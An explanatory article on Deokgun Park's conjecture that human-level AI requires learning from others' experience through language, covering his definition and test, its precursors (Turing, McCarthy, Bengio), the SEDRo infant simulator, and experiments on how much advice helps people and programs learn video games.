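# Learning from Others' Experience Through Language as a Route to Human-Level AI

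## The conjecture and the ideas it builds on

Human-level artificial intelligence is the long-standing goal of building a machine that can do the range of things a person can do. In *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Deokgun Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Arlington, proposed that human intelligence differs from every other kind because people learn from the experience of others through language. He conjectured that a machine would have to be able to do the same to count as human-level.

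People often learn from others' experience through language. Suppose a new postman hears from a colleague that the dog behind the green gate bites. From then on he leaves the parcels at the gate. No dog has bitten him, and he may never have seen this one, but he now acts much as his bitten colleague does. Park uses *experience* to mean a sequence of observations and actions, together with any rewards received. The colleague's experience includes the gate, the walk up the path, the dog and the bite. The postman's experience is second-hand because he received it as a description. In *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Park described the goal of the field as a robot butler with the same ability, which could look up the recipe for an unfamiliar dish and learn to cook it.

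### Terms from machine learning

Park states the conjecture in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and then getting a reward or not. A *reward* is a signal of how good the learner's present situation is, and a *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates reward with chess, where it might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

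Rewards like these arrive only when the game is over, so the player needs some way to judge a move in the middle of it. That is the job of the *action value*, the total future reward a learner expects from taking a given action in a given situation. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, the r's are the rewards that follow, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

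If the postman values a thank-you at the door at 1, a bite at −20, and dropping the parcel at the gate at 0, then before he knows about the dog, walking up to the door has an action value of about 1, so he does it. If he comes to think that half his visits will end in a bite instead of a thank-you, the value falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−20) = −9.5, and he leaves the parcel at the gate. With reinforcement learning, he would learn this by being bitten. Park conjectures that people can also learn it from a verbal description, which updates their action values as if they had experienced the situations, actions and rewards themselves.

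The remaining terms come from language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. A *language model* learns to predict the next piece of text and stores what it learns in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of mostly human-made text. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* that it expects the model to reason with human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

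Last, the *context* is the text a model is given to work from when it answers, such as the user's question or an attached manual. The model can use this text without any change to its weights. A warning about the dog could reach a language model as one sentence in a huge amount of pretraining text, as an item in a fine-tuning set, or as a line in the context, and these routes may not work equally well.

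### Three levels of intelligence

Park supports the conjecture by classifying intelligence according to how an agent acquires its policy. He starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's broad definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An earthworm meets this definition because it uses light receptors and vibration sensors to avoid the sun and predators. It even has a kind of general intelligence, since it feeds, mates and survives in a changing environment. Earthworm-level intelligence is not the goal of AI research, so Park prefers the term "human-level" to "artificial general intelligence".

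The earthworm is his example of Level 1, where the whole policy is instinct and only evolution can change it. Evolution is slow, though, and the genes would have to specify in advance what to do in every environment the animal might meet.

An animal at Level 2, such as the rat in Park's 2020 example, can also change its policy during its lifetime by learning from its own experience and rewards. It can learn about a new kind of food that its genes did not prepare it for. But Park points out that a rabbit meeting its first wolf can't learn by trial. If it tried responses at random, it would die before it could use what it learned, so it has to rely on instinct. Park concludes that Level 2 animals still act mostly on instinct, because nature is too hostile for learning by trial to be the main source of a policy.

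At Level 3, an agent avoids the problem by learning from the experience of others, such as someone else's encounter with the wolf. This does not require language. Park notes that researchers have found observational learning in primates, birds, rats, reptiles and invertebrates. With language, however, the agent does not have to be present at the demonstration. Park therefore places human intelligence at Level 3 *with language*, and regards people as the only known species that uses language to learn from one another.

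Park adds that the levels classify behaviours better than species. His own examples show why, since a rat that flees by instinct, learns about a new food by tasting it and learns something else by watching another rat has shown all three levels. He also describes the scheme as his own idea, made for AI research, and concedes that it does not do justice to the diversity of animal life. It is therefore not evidence that language is what sets humans apart. It does provide an argument that, wherever a mistake can kill, an animal that learns from others has an advantage over one that learns only from its own experience.

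### Four claims in one conjecture

Park's proposal bundles together several claims that different evidence would confirm or refute.

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying claim | Language can carry experience well enough to replace living through it | Abilities that people still have to acquire first-hand, however much anyone tells them |
| Human claim | Human-level intelligence in people depends on learning from others through language | People who reach the full range of human ability without learning in this way |
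| Machine claim | A machine must also learn this way to reach human level | A machine that matches people across the board after learning only from its own trials |
| Sufficiency claim | Learning from people's language is enough to reach human level | A machine that has learned nearly everything in human text and lacks some human ability that more text cannot supply |

Park makes a strong claim about how well language carries experience, since he wants a description to have the same effect on the policy as the event. He calls learning through language the essential characteristic of human intelligence. He also claims that machines need this ability to reach human-level artificial intelligence, but this is partly a stipulation, because his formal definition excludes any machine without it, whatever else the machine can do. The claim about machines can be tested only if "human level" means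 doing what people can do, however the machine learned to do it.

Park does not claim that reading is sufficient for human-level intelligence. In 2021 he listed what language systems could already do, including newspaper opinion pieces by OpenAI's model GPT-3 and better-than-human scores on most parts of a standard language test, but he still asked whether any of them had human-level intelligence. For him the answer depended on whether a sentence changes what the agent does. He also requires grounding, the link between a word and the perceptions and actions it stands for. On his laboratory's page, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the description and the signals of the senses and muscles must be transferable into each other. His own project therefore puts a simulated baby, with eyes, touch sensors and its own reward system, in a simulated home with a mother who talks to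 it. The abstract of the 2020 paper does use the word "sufficient", but it refers to a test. Park thinks that an agent able to acquire language without explicit rewards has shown the capacity for human-level intelligence.

The human claim could be true even if the strong carrying claim is false. Descriptions may be a poor replacement for experience, as a book may be for someone learning to swim. People could still depend on language for their intelligence if they used it to learn what to practise and which mistakes to avoid, though descriptions would then have to convey at least some useful information.

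The claim about humans could be true even if the claim about machines is false. A person has only one body and one lifetime in which to learn by trial and error, while a program in a simulator can die and restart many times. Park mentions AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, whose agents reportedly went through as much as 200 years of real-time play. If simulation could supply that much experience for the rest of life, a machine might not need advice from others. This is doubtful, because StarCraft comes with its own simulator and most of life does not.

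The sufficiency claim requires the most of language. If it is true, anything that descriptions cannot convey must be either unnecessary for human-level intelligence or something a learner can reconstruct from what descriptions do convey.

### Earlier statements in AI

The idea that a machine should learn by being told is nearly as old as the computer. Turing (1950) suggested that instead of writing a program to simulate an adult mind, engineers should write one that simulates a child's and then educate it. He considered teaching by reward and punishment, and had tried it on a simple "child machine" of his own, with modest success. He objected that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment can give the pupil no more than a yes or no. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many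 times before learning it.

Turing therefore wanted the machine to also receive orders in a symbolic language through "unemotional" channels, so that it would need far fewer rewards and punishments. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education doesn't depend on sight or hearing as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Turing's argument is still the simplest case for the machine claim. It shows that reward alone gives a learner little information, but leaves open how much the learner could pick up from whatever else it observes.

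In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he gave at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the advice taker, a program whose behaviour a user could improve merely by making statements to it. McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. On *John McCarthy's Home Page*, he called the paper probably the first on logical AI.

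McCarthy's example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which adjusted how much weight it gave to various features of a position and avoided lines of play that had lost before. It could not have discovered an abstract principle of the game such as "the opposition", because nothing in the program could express one. The only way McCarthy knew to express abstractions was in language, by which he meant a formal language, probably a form of logic. He planned to first build a program that could be told things, and perhaps to tell it afterwards how to learn from experience. Park's levels have the reverse order, with learning from one's own rewards before learning from others.

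More than half a century later, Bengio's *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) gave a reason why a learner might need other people. Bengio assumed that a brain learns as an artificial neural network does, by many small adjustments that each reduce its errors a little. Such a learner can get stuck at a solution that no small adjustment improves, although a much better one exists, like a ball that settles in a shallow valley when a much deeper one lies elsewhere. Bengio argued that the problem is worse for abstract concepts, because they need many layers of processing and a single learner is unlikely to find them by chance.

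Other people can supply hints. Suppose two people look at the same scene and one of them names something in it. The listener is always trying to predict what comes next, including what others will say, so they have to form a concept that makes that word predictable. The listener thus gains the concept without copying any connections from the speaker's brain. With richer language, they don't need to share a scene, since a speaker can describe a danger that isn't present. Bengio wrote that language replaces "real" examples with indirect ones, which is very close to the conjecture Park made eight years later.

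Bengio's evidence came from experiments in which deep networks did worse as researchers added layers and trained them all together, but better when each layer first got its own training signal. Engineers have since learned to train far deeper networks without this help, so the analogy with people is weaker than it looked in 2012, and Bengio left testing his hypotheses on people to future work. The mechanism he proposed, learning by predicting other people's words, has held up best, although his listener can also see what the words are about.

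The Stanford psychologists Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017) made the case to AI researchers that machines that learn and think like people must be able to learn from others. Their short commentary, *Avoiding frostbite*, responded to an article by Brenden Lake and colleagues about building such machines. In their view, social learning is faster, and language gives access to information that is abstract or that nobody can observe directly. Language also lets knowledge build up across generations, so that people and machines can learn what no individual could learn in a lifetime.

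A year later, Jonathan Connell of IBM reached much the same view from robotics. *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (Connell, 2018) attributes most of human-level intelligence to acquired culture, noting that people learn to cook macaroni and cheese by being told how, not by experimenting. Connell considered shouting "Bad dog!" at a robot a hopeless way to teach it, since the owner usually knows exactly what went wrong and could explain it. He also built a robot that learned new nouns and verbs from spoken instruction at a tabletop, but only after he had programmed in a set of basic words tied to its camera and arm.

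Turing wanted to use language to give machines orders, McCarthy to give them facts, and Bengio to give them hints about concepts. Park wants language to convey a whole experience, including how rewarding it felt, and to change the listener much as the experience itself would. In his example, a person who has never seen cola tries the dark, fizzy liquid, likes it, and becomes more likely to choose it again. A friend's report that the drink was black and sparkling and tasted good should have a similar effect. Park objected that earlier researchers had taught their agents words by rewarding them for obeying instructions, much as people train dogs. Such an agent may learn which object "black sparkling drink" refers to, but the reward is used to teach the words, and the agent still needs another way to learn what "it tasted good" means for its next choice.

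## What it means to learn an experience from a description

In Park's definition of experience, a reward is a special kind of sensory input that comes from the agent's own reward system. When someone drinks cola, for example, the pleasure comes from their own body. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with a dollar bill, which may please a person in one culture but mean nothing to someone who has never seen money. Another example is eating three identical burgers for lunch and enjoying the last one less than the first.

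A friend who says that cola tasted good is reporting on their own reward system, and the listener has to guess how well that predicts their own response. Someone who loves bitter drinks can describe tonic water accurately and still lead a listener to try a drink they hate. Park compares hearing a description with having the experience oneself, and by that standard even an accurate description can fall short if the speaker and listener have different tastes.

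### Alarms, reports, orders and rules

Two of Park's other examples involve dolphins, which use sounds to coordinate. In the first, a dolphin hears from another that a shark is near. In the second, which is hypothetical, a dolphin hears that taking a certain bait was painful.

A dolphin that already flees from sharks will swim away when it hears the alarm, but its policy for dealing with sharks stays the same. The alarm changes s, the dolphin's estimate of the situation, and leaves the action values Q(s, a) unchanged. The story about the bait can change the dolphin's policy by lowering the value of biting, so the dolphin may ignore the same bait a week later, when no other dolphin is there to warn it.

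Orders and general rules can also change what a listener does, but neither describes an experience. If the postman's colleague had only said "Leave the parcels at the gate", the postman would have left them there without learning why, and he would not know what to do if he met the dog in the street. An order also works only if the listener has some reason to obey, and learning to obey for a reward, as dogs do, takes only Park's Level 2. A rule such as "Never walk up to a strange dog" may sum up hundreds of bites without describing any of them.

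| Message | Example | What changes in the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | "There is a shark" | The estimate of the present situation |
| Report | "I took that bait and it hurt" | The value of an action whenever that situation comes up |
| Order | "Leave the parcels at the gate" | The action, as long as there is a reason to obey |
| Rule | "Never walk up to a strange dog" | The value of an action in many situations |

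Park planned to use sentences such as "The red ball is delicious" and "The blue pyramid is hot" in his test. These are closer to rules than to reports, because they state a lasting fact about an object without describing anyone's encounter with it. An agent could therefore learn from them without being able to learn from a story.

The distinction between alarms and reports also depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation includes everything the dolphin remembers hearing, the bait story is one more observation, and the dolphin could respond to it by following a fixed policy of avoiding whatever has hurt others. This matters for language models, because when a model heeds a warning in its context, whether it seems to have learned anything depends on whether an observer looks at its weights or its behaviour.

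### The definition as a comparison of two learners

According to Park's definition, an agent has human-level artificial intelligence if, for every feasible experience, there is a sequence of symbols that updates its policy as much as living through the experience would. Let π be the policy beforehand, e an experience, d a description, and U the process by which the agent turns its old policy and whatever it has just received into a new policy. The definition then becomes:

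For every e there is a d such that U(π, d) = U(π, e)

The right-hand side is the policy of someone who has drunk the cola, and the left-hand side is the policy the same person would have if they had only heard about it.

The equation has two loopholes. An agent that never learns anything satisfies it, because both sides equal π, so even Park's earthworm would qualify. The definition must also require that the experience changes the policy. The second loophole is that a "sequence of symbols" need not be language. A robot could send its complete sensor log, as a string of digits, to another robot of the same model, which could then train on the log as if it had been there. To rule this out, the description has to be something a person could say or write.

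Park's 2020 abstract refers to action values, while the definition refers to the policy, which is easier to match. Suppose the postman thinks his colleague's story is true with probability p. Walking up to the door is worth −9.5 if the story is true and 1 if it is false, so its action value is −9.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 10.5p. Leaving the parcel at the gate is worth 0, so he stays at the gate whenever p is above about 0.095. A postman who fully trusts his colleague and one who puts the chance at 20 per cent will therefore both stay at the gate, although their action values for walking up are −9.5 and −1.1. If the value of the thank-you at the door rises from 1 to 10, the doubtful postman walks up but the trusting one still doesn't. Testing whether two policies match therefore requires more than one situation.

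Park planned such a comparison as the last of six experiments. One agent would touch a red ball and feel pain, another would hear "The red ball is hot", and the researchers would compare how their policies changed. He did not specify the details, but a program makes a well-matched test possible because the experimenter can copy it:

1. Make three identical copies of the agent.
2. Let one copy touch the ball and feel pain. Tell another that the ball is hot. Tell the last something irrelevant, such as "The ball is round".
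3. Switch off learning, so that nobody learns from the test itself.
4. Put each copy in a room with the ball 100 times and count how often it touches it.

Suppose the copy that heard the irrelevant sentence touches the ball 80 times, the burnt copy 10 times and the warned copy 45 times. The warning reduced touching by 35 and the burn reduced it by 70, so the description had half the effect of the experience. The experimenter should then try a blue ball, a red cube and another room, because the burnt copy might now avoid everything red while the warned copy avoids only the ball. People can't be copied, so an experimenter would have to assign them at random to two large groups.

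### Hard cases

If one of two identical twins practises riding a bicycle for an afternoon while the other listens to the best explanation anyone can give, the first will be able to ride and the second will fall off. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning*, mention riding a bicycle as something people learn by repetition. Park can't exclude this case by saying that practice isn't an experience, since every wobble and correction is part of a sequence of sensory inputs and actions. The usual account is that riding depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that its owner cannot fully put into words. A spoken explanation still helps, because a beginner who knows to steer towards the side they are falling to will probably learn faster.

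Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary tests Park's definition on perception. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson asked whether she learns anything when she leaves the room and sees red. For Park's definition, the question is whether seeing red changes her policy in a way that no description could have. David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new facts. If he is right, Mary is a counterexample to the definition, since she can now pick out a ripe tomato at a glance and could not before. Daniel Dennett replied that someone who really knew everything physical about colour would recognise it at first sight, in which case description was enough. On another view, Mary learns what red is like but behaves no differently. The definition would not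 cover that kind of learning, because it concerns only what an agent does.

False reports are another problem for this definition. If an agent responds to every description as it would to the event, a liar can change its policy as easily as an honest friend can. People sensibly discount what they hear according to who says it, but when they discount a true report, they update less than they would have from the experience, so they fail a strict version of the definition. Testers should include false descriptions from unreliable speakers and penalize agents that believe them.

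The definition is also unclear about listeners who don't know the words in a description. Someone who doesn't know "sparkling" can't learn much from the description of cola. But the definition only requires that some description would work, and a speaker could explain that the drink is full of tiny bubbles. That explanation relies on other words, and the listener must understand some of them from their own experience, so what a description can convey depends on what the listener has lived through. For example, a child who has never felt heat or pain can learn little from "The red ball is hot".

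No person satisfies the definition, since the bicycle example alone excludes everyone. A person blind from birth would fail on far more experiences without being any less intelligent. A graded version of the definition would use the measure from the matched test. Testers would choose a range of experiences, measure how much of each one's effect a description achieves, and average the results. A machine would be human-level in this respect if its average was at least as high as people's on the same experiences and descriptions. The bicycle example would then lower the scores of both people and machines.

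A drawback is that the result depends partly on which experiences are chosen, since kitchen hazards are easier to describe than circus skills. The score for a single experience can also exceed one, because a child who touches a hot pan learns about that pan, while a parent's warning may cover the oven and the iron as well.

### The language acquisition test

Park concedes that nobody could check every feasible experience, because there is no limit to them, so he proposes a language acquisition test. A child who grows up in a jungle without people does not acquire language because the environment doesn't provide it, and animal cubs do not acquire it even if people raise them like babies, because they lack the capability. Park concludes that an agent that acquires some language in an environment with people to teach it has the capability for human-level intelligence. *A Definition and a Test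 for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* presents this test as more practical than the Turing test or a test in which a robot must pass college exams, because both assume the machine already knows a language.

In 2021 Park made the test stricter by defining a *set of language*, which contains pairs of an experience and a description that update the agent's policy equally. The agent has to start with an empty set and acquire at least one pair, so merely repeating a word does not count.

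Park offers a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first case and that whenever it holds for one case it also holds for the next, so it holds for all of them. His first case is an agent that acquires a pair without relying on any language it already has. He then argues that the agent can keep adding pairs until it finds a description for any given experience.

An agent that can learn its first words cannot necessarily learn the rest. A program with room for only fifty words could learn the first one unaided but would never learn the fifty-first. Unlimited memory would not solve the problem, because an agent might keep learning names for objects forever without learning "yesterday" or "unless". Park therefore needs to assume that whatever lets an agent learn its first words is enough for the rest. He states this assumption without proof on a University of Texas at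 Arlington page, where he writes that he believes a model with the vocabulary of a two-year-old could easily be extended to reading because its concepts would be grounded.

Animals that learn words are evidence against Park's claim. Rico, a border collie studied in Leipzig, knew the names of about 200 objects, and another border collie, Chaser, learned more than 1,000. Neither went on to learn from stories. Park could reply that dogs learn names through play and praise, while his abstract specifies language acquisition without explicit rewards.

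Kanzi, a bonobo, is a harder case for Park's theorem. He picked up his first keyboard symbols while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he had carried out about 70% of some 660 spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old girl had. If this counts as acquiring part of a language, the theorem implies that a bonobo has the capability for human-level intelligence, and Park's premise about animal cubs is false. Park could answer that requests are orders and that Kanzi never showed he could learn from a report. But by that standard a handful of first words would not be enough for a machine to pass either, and the tester would have to check directly whether it can learn from reports.

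Park's 2020 paper argued that an agent needs basic skills before it can learn from recordings, citing Patricia Kuhl's finding that infants learned from a Chinese tutor in the room but not from a video of the same tutoring. Language models have since become fluent without the environment that Park thought necessary. They learned by predicting recorded text, with no caregiver and no body. They read far more than any child hears, so we can infer little about infants from them, but they show that a machine can acquire language without a caregiver.

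Caregivers seem to help machines learn faster. According to *Less is More* (2025), a robot learned to point at objects sooner when its simulated caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter with each success.

Whether a language model passes depends on the version of the test. It passes the 2020 version because it acquired language during pretraining without explicit rewards. The 2021 version cannot be applied to a model that has only text, because the model cannot touch the red ball and so has no first-hand experience to compare with the description. Once a model controls a robot or a web browser, things happen to it, and an experimenter can make the comparison.

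Park could have used a series of tests instead of a single pass or fail. Dupoux (2016), in *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, had already proposed comparing machines with people at several linguistic levels, using tests designed for each. Such a series would show where a learner stops, whereas Park's proof assumes it never does.

### SEDRo, the simulated nursery

Raising a robot like a child would be expensive, and no two attempts would be alike. Park's group therefore began building a simulated home for a baby and a mother. *SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) describes a Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics that covers development from the womb to twelve months of age. The baby has 2,110 touch sensors, and each eye sees sharply in the centre and less clearly around it. The baby sees nothing in the womb and is near-sighted for the first three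 months, and its muscles are at first too weak for crawling.

*Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020) describes SEDRo, a simulation of a baby and its mother. SEDRo supplies a number for how full the baby's stomach is but no rewards, so a researcher using it has to program a reward system that makes food pleasant and hunger unpleasant. When the baby is hungry, it has to cry, and the mother then walks over and feeds it. She also holds up toys and names them. Her speech reaches the baby as a stream of coded letters without tone of voice, which the paper's researchers regarded as a limitation because tone helps real babies learn.

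Park's example of a first word is "water". A thirsty baby cries by instinct, the mother brings a drink and says "Water!", and after enough repetitions the baby may say "Wada" to get one. The drink relieves the baby's thirst, which is a reward in Park's own sense. He says there are no explicit rewards here, and it is true that no programmer awards points for the right word, but the difference from a dog that sits for a biscuit is smaller than he suggests. That leaves his conjecture that the baby learns by predicting which sights, sounds and feelings go together, so that the word becomes linked to the whole episode.

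The simulated mother was the hardest part to build. Park proposed recording 100 pairs of mothers and children at play. If 20 of the children touched a toy duck, the simulated mother would pick one of 20 recorded responses at random when the agent touched it. She could speak on a schedule or react to something the baby did, but she could not hold a conversation. Pothula and colleagues expected this to be too little to teach language beyond the level of a one-year-old. At best, then, SEDRo could have taught the agent a few words. The final test used whole sentences such as "The red ball is hot", which the agent would have had to learn to understand without SEDRo.

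Park's group does not seem to have reached the language test. In 2022 it turned to the fourth of the six experiments Park had planned in 2021, learning from reward in a few trials. Park and colleagues proposed a "Virtual Skinner Box", named after Skinner's device for training animals, in which a simulated robot would meet an unfamiliar lever and light and have to learn how to respond in fewer than ten trials. This is Level 2 learning and involves no language. Park left Arlington in December 2023 and became a research scientist in neurology at Stanford, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Park, 2024). It lists SEDRo as open-source software and the 2020 paper as a 2023 conference publication, but no paper about an agent taking the language test.

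Other researchers have continued to simulate infants, mostly without language. Mattern, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *MIMo*, built a model of an 18-month-old that can learn to reach, stand up and catch a ball. They contrast children, who choose much of their own experience, with language models that passively "digest" data. Their model could not hear, and *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (2025) still listed social partners as future work. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added an adult to MIMo. Their short survey of infant simulators does not mention SEDRo, which already had a mother character who could feed a baby. The new caregiver replays the recorded movements of an actor holding a doll. She holds and strokes the passive infant, and the system records what the infant sees and feels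 but no speech.

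## How much advice saves over trial and error

Park planned to compare an agent that burns itself on a red ball with one that only hears that the ball is hot. Video games allow a similar comparison with people, because losing a life in a game does no harm. Researchers can give some players advice, let others learn by trial and error, and count how many lives each group loses.

### Advice as evidence

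Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, treat advice as a kind of evidence, which a player combines with what they see happen in the game. They use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of how the game works. It is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen, including the results of an action. E is the player's own experience of the game, and L is the advice in words.

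- P(T) is how plausible the theory was before the player saw or heard anything.
- P(E | T) is how likely the player's experience would be if the theory were true.
- P(L | T) is how likely a speaker who believed the theory would be to give this advice.
- P(T | E, L) is how plausible the theory is once the player has taken both into account.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The player multiplies the three numbers for each possible theory and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

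Suppose a player meets a red square in a new game and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that red kills. Someone who has played before warns them that it does. A careful speaker might give this warning with probability 0.9 if red kills and 0.05 if it doesn't. Multiplying these by the player's initial probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for red being deadly and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for it being harmless. The player should now put the chance that red kills at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 0.82.

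A careless speaker, who mixes up the colours, might give the same warning with probability 0.4 when red is harmless. The theory that red is harmless then scores 0.32, and the chance that red kills is only 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. The player would need to hear the warning from four careless speakers, each judging independently, to be more convinced than by one careful speaker.

Touching the red square would show whether it is deadly, but the player might die. Suppose that a harmless red square gives an extra life, and that the player meets red squares in 100 different games, 20 of which have deadly ones.

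| What the player does | Deaths | Extra lives | Net lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always touches red, with no adviser | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| Touches red unless a careful adviser warns against it | 2 | 76 | +74 |
| Touches red unless a careless adviser warns against it | 2 | 48 | +46 |

Both advisers prevent 18 deaths, but the careless one also scares the player away from 32 extra lives, and the player would do better to ignore that adviser. If each death took away ten lives, however, obeying the careless adviser would gain 28 lives over the 100 games, while always touching red would lose 120 and never touching it would gain none. An unreliable warning can therefore be worth heeding when the danger is severe, like the wolf in Park's example, which could kill a rabbit that investigates.

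### Ten unfamiliar games

Colas and colleagues tested people, and a computer program that uses the formula, on ten small video games. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares. The player controls the dark blue square and has to work out what the other colours do. In *beesAndBirds*, for example, the player wins by reaching a green square. Yellow and orange squares are deadly, but the player can free a light green square that can destroy them.

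The researchers recruited 122 adults online and kept the 120 who managed at least one level in most of their games. Each person played five games of four levels. Forty people learned only by playing, forty also read a message from an earlier human player before each game, and forty read one from the program instead. Afterwards they wrote advice for the next player, and they had a reason to write it well because they received the same bonus as its reader. The instructions gave players 15 lives per game, but the paper's overview says 10, and the main results cover what players solved within 10 lives.

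The program learns and gives advice as follows:

1. It keeps 20 candidate theories. Each is a complete set of rules that the program can run as a game, and it starts out favouring theories with fewer rules.
2. After each event, it replays its last move 20 times under each theory and counts how often the same thing happens. This gives P(E | T).
3. It describes each theory to a language model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, and calculates how likely that model would be to write exactly the advice received. This gives P(L | T). For instance, "avoid yellow at all cost!" is a more likely message from someone who believes that yellow kills.
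4. It changes the theories one rule at a time, mostly keeping changes that make them more plausible. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about the advice, such as what happens to yellow squares when they touch dark blue ones, and the program uses the answers to decide which changes to try.
5. It chooses a goal that would help it win or that its 20 theories disagree about, and plans ten moves ahead using its best theory.
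6. To advise others, it describes its best theory to the same language model, which turns the description into a message.

About two-thirds of the program's gain from advice came from the multiple-choice questions, which let it use the advice to decide which theories to consider. The rest came from using the advice to judge theories it already had. A game with only five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, so a learner can't weigh them all and may never think of the right one. Colas and colleagues scored each player from 0 to 1 by how many levels they solved and how quickly. Advice raised the program's score by 0.030 without the questions, and the questions added another 0.058.

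Without advice, the median person solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the program solved all ten. Advice from human players cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. On the 0-to-1 score, people gained 0.12 and the program gained 0.04. The program probably gained less because it already needed so few attempts that it had little room to improve.

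Warnings reduced deaths, as the formula predicts. In four of the games, people and programs that read about a danger died 37% to 67% less often than those that hadn't. In *relational*, where players have to push objects together to make new ones, those who read about this found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster.

People learned about as much from the program's messages as from other people's. They gained 0.15 from the program's advice and 0.12 from human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The program did better with messages in its own style than with those people wrote, even when it based its messages on a human player's games. People wrote things like "take time to look for safe patterns" or compared an orange square to the Terminator. Human readers could use such remarks, but the program could not turn them into rules.

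Advice helped people least in *aliens*, *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*, which depend on fast reactions. In *plaqueAttack*, players who read in a message that they could revive their allies learned to do it 43% to 62% faster, but people's overall results hardly improved, since a player who knows what to shoot can still press the key too late.

Most of the messages were rules or orders, and few described what had happened to the writer. All the players also had the same game rules and wanted to win, so readers didn't have to guess whether they shared the writer's tastes, as they would with a friend's report about cola. The study is good evidence that people can pass on rules through language, but it does not test Park's idea that language can also convey how rewarding an experience was.

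### Bad advice and partial knowledge

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. One player of *relational* told the next to push the blue squares into the orange ones, when they had to touch yellow. In *avoidGeorge*, one person and one run of the program read a false warning that green squares were dangerous. Both avoided green completely for the first three lives, while other players touched it about five times on average. These are only two cases, but they show that a false warning is hard to correct because the listener avoids the thing that would disprove it.

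The program was poorly equipped to deal with such errors. In the slides for a talk about the study, Colas and colleagues explain that working out the rules from advice should involve considering what the speaker had seen and concluded. This was too hard to compute, so they had the program assume that the speaker knew the true rules. The human players, by contrast, read in their instructions that the messages might contain mistakes.

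Colas and colleagues also let the language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, play by itself, with instructions to reflect, plan and keep notes. It solved the first level in only three of the ten games and never got past it. Human advice made no significant difference. The same model had usefully interpreted messages inside the larger program, so understanding warnings was evidently not its main problem. Its notes showed that it had trouble working out rules from what it saw, and making and carrying out plans of several steps. The model was released in 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

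In another experiment, modelled on earlier chains of human players, ten copies of the program played one after another. Each had two lives, then wrote a message for the next. Scores improved in eight of the ten games, and the first copy had already mastered the other two. A chain uses 20 lives, more than a single program needed to solve a game alone, but no copy loses more than two. Advice spreads trial and error over many learners, which matters most when each has only a few lives.

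In *relational* and *plaqueAttack*, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In *relational*, one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, even for a player who knows the rules. In *plaqueAttack*, a player can survive either by shooting the attackers or by winning back damaged bases. A message usually described only one of these strategies, and its readers didn't try the other.

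### Telling and showing

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, tested a more reliable source of advice, the original instruction manual for the Atari game *Frostbite*. In the game, the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. One group played without help, another read the manual first, and a third watched a recording, less than a minute and a half long, of a fairly good player. Each group had about 70 people.

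In their first game, people without help averaged 356 points, those who had watched the recording averaged 1,144, and those who had read the manual averaged 1,848. Tsividis and colleagues estimate that either kind of help was equivalent to about five minutes of ordinary play. The difference between reading and watching is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

A saving of five minutes is small compared with how long a machine needed. On four Atari games, including *Frostbite*, people took only a few minutes to overtake a reinforcement learning program that had practised for 115 hours. They did this without a manual, so advice about the game cannot explain most of their lead. They must have used knowledge they already had, which the formula represents as P(T), the plausibility of each theory before play begins.

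When Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish and crabs in *Frostbite* beyond recognition, players scored about the same as before, but the water, ice and igloo were still easy to identify. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) removed most of the familiar cues from a game, and people then needed more than 20 minutes to finish it instead of about two. Players may have learned that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous from their own experience, from other people or both, and these experiments cannot tell which. The experiments measure what a new piece of advice adds for someone who already knows a lot.

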